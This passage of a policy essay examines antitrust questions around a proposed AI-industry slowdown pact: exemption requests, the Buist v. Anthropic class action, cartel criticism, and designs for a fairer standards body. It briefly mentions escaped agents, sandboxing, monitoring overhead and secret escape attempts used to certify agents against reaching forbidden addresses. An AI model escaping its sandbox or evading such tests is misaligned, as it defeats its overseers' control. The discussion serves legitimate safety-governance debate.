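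Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, a request it describes as much larger than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse". That charge is too strong for the kind of talks Amodei describes, because discussing pace carries real legal risk. It is fairer when applied to a broad exemption, which could also protect agreements that have little to do with safety.

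Companies have one good reason to complain about uncertainty. The government used to publish guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" in which it would not normally object, but the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that antitrust agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none by July. Mondaq later reported that the Justice Department was considering an update.

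Until new guidelines appear, a company can describe a plan to the department and ask for a business review, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But a favourable review does not bind private plaintiffs. Only Congress can reliably protect a company from them, so a waiver from an agency alone would not have protected the companies from a suit by their own customers.

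Congress has considered a narrower proposal from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to copy their data. In September, Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill. As described, it would protect warnings about an escaped agent but not a boycott or a slowdown.

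### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (called xAI in other reports) in a federal court in California on 18 September. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the complaint makes a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The subscribers want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, and they hope to represent other paying customers across the country.

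The plaintiffs' evidence is mostly public. Amodei proposed coordination in his essay, Musk replied that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". The complaint treats the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and alleges that company representatives had met regularly since then. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) adds that the complaint uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

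The public statements are weaker evidence than they first appear. Agreeing that an industry should slow down does not commit anyone to a schedule, and the complaint alleges only that Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, which was to admit outside evaluators. The July statement was a request for the government to support a global effort, and such requests are normally protected. Asking for a waiver may be a sign of caution more than guilt. The alleged meetings could matter much more, but outsiders do not know what the companies discussed there.

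The subscribers would also have difficulty proving damages. They argue that they pay the same price for products that will improve more slowly than they would have under competition, but concede that this effect had not yet appeared. They would have to estimate how good ChatGPT or Claude would have become without the alleged agreement, which is hard when progress is so uneven. An injunction would not require this estimate.

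Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers do not object to any company slowing down on its own for safety. On that view, Anthropic's later decision to postpone training its next model was lawful if Anthropic made it alone.

The case was still at an early stage on 4 December. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to arbitration, which the subscribers opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to separate the company from the case, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether an illegal agreement existed, and no court was known to have decided it since. When Levine wrote in early October, the first case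 conference was due on 23 December.

Another lawsuit asks for the opposite result. On 12 November, four advocacy groups asked a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The two suits can be reconciled, because companies that stopped under a court order would not need the private agreement to which the subscribers object.

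### Would joint rules protect the leaders?

An agreement can be lawful and still favour the companies that wrote it. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel", and its head fears that they will write rules to protect their lead. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies.

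Shared controls could favour the largest developers because of fixed costs. If certification cost $2 million a year, a developer with $20 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on certification, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.01%. The leaders could also choose tests that their own systems already pass, and would know about changes before anyone else. aicentral points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model may reach the market. The article overstates how far the leaders have already agreed on thresholds, since their safety frameworks still differ, but the concern would apply to SAFA if it set common ones.

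Cohere has its own commercial interest in looser rules. Its safety framework received the lowest score of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues examined, so it might have to change more than its larger rivals to meet a demanding standard. But Cohere signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests it objects more to who writes common promises than to the promises themselves.

Developers of open models do not control the computers that run their models. A rule that made developers guarantee the sandbox around every copy would therefore in effect prohibit open models, even if it applied to all developers. A rule for whoever runs the agent would avoid this and put the duty on the person who can close the network connection. There would still be a reason to treat open models differently, because a careless or hostile user can run one without any sandbox.

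The Chinese state newspaper China Daily has raised the same question about membership, calling the proposed arrangement a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). The newspaper has an interest in criticising American companies, particularly as Amodei also hoped in his essay to widen the US lead over China. But its point about timing is reasonable, since companies that join later will have less influence over the first rules.

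Mark Zuckerberg goes further and opposes any coordination between the companies. He thinks each should answer for the safety of its own products. This makes responsibility clear and avoids most of the antitrust risk. It also lets companies try different controls, so a flaw in one design does not expose everyone. Kanter similarly argues that AI firms do not need to coordinate to deliver safe products.

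The weakness in Zuckerberg's position is that the owner of a hacked server is usually not a customer. Such victims can hold a company responsible only if they can identify it and make it pay, and both were difficult in 2026. Making each company separately responsible would work better if the law required companies to notify victims and made them clearly liable for break-ins, but those would also be shared rules, written by a government.

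### What would make the rules fairer?

Supporters of joint rules can reply that the strictest ones would fall on the leaders first. Hassabis proposed exempting models below a capability threshold, which would spare most small developers. The leaders have also already accepted burdens that many competitors have not, such as the 20% computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring. Amodei now wants Congress to make the rules mandatory, so the companies would not decide who has to follow them. That answers the charge of a private cartel better than Ferguson's worry about regulation combined with an exemption, because large companies can also shape a law to their advantage and can afford more lobbyists.

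Well-designed rules can answer more of the criticism than good motives can. Open membership, with fees that small developers can afford, would help. But *Allied Tube* shows that open membership is not enough, because the steel makers won the vote by filling an open association with their own people. A standards body should therefore limit each company's votes, including those of its subsidiaries and business partners, and reserve seats for customers, independent researchers and people whose systems agents might reach.

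Published tests would make it harder to hide a preference for a member's product. They should measure results, such as whether an agent can reach a forbidden address, and not require a particular design. Non-members should be able to take the tests on the same terms as members, including the fee. Some escape attempts used in the tests may have to stay secret so that developers cannot prepare for them, but the body can publish the scoring rules in advance and the attempts once they are retired. A developer that fails should get the reasons in writing and be able to appeal to people who do not work for its competitors.

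The rules should also depend on what an agent can access, not only on how capable its model is. A two-person company could then meet the network requirement by running its agent offline.
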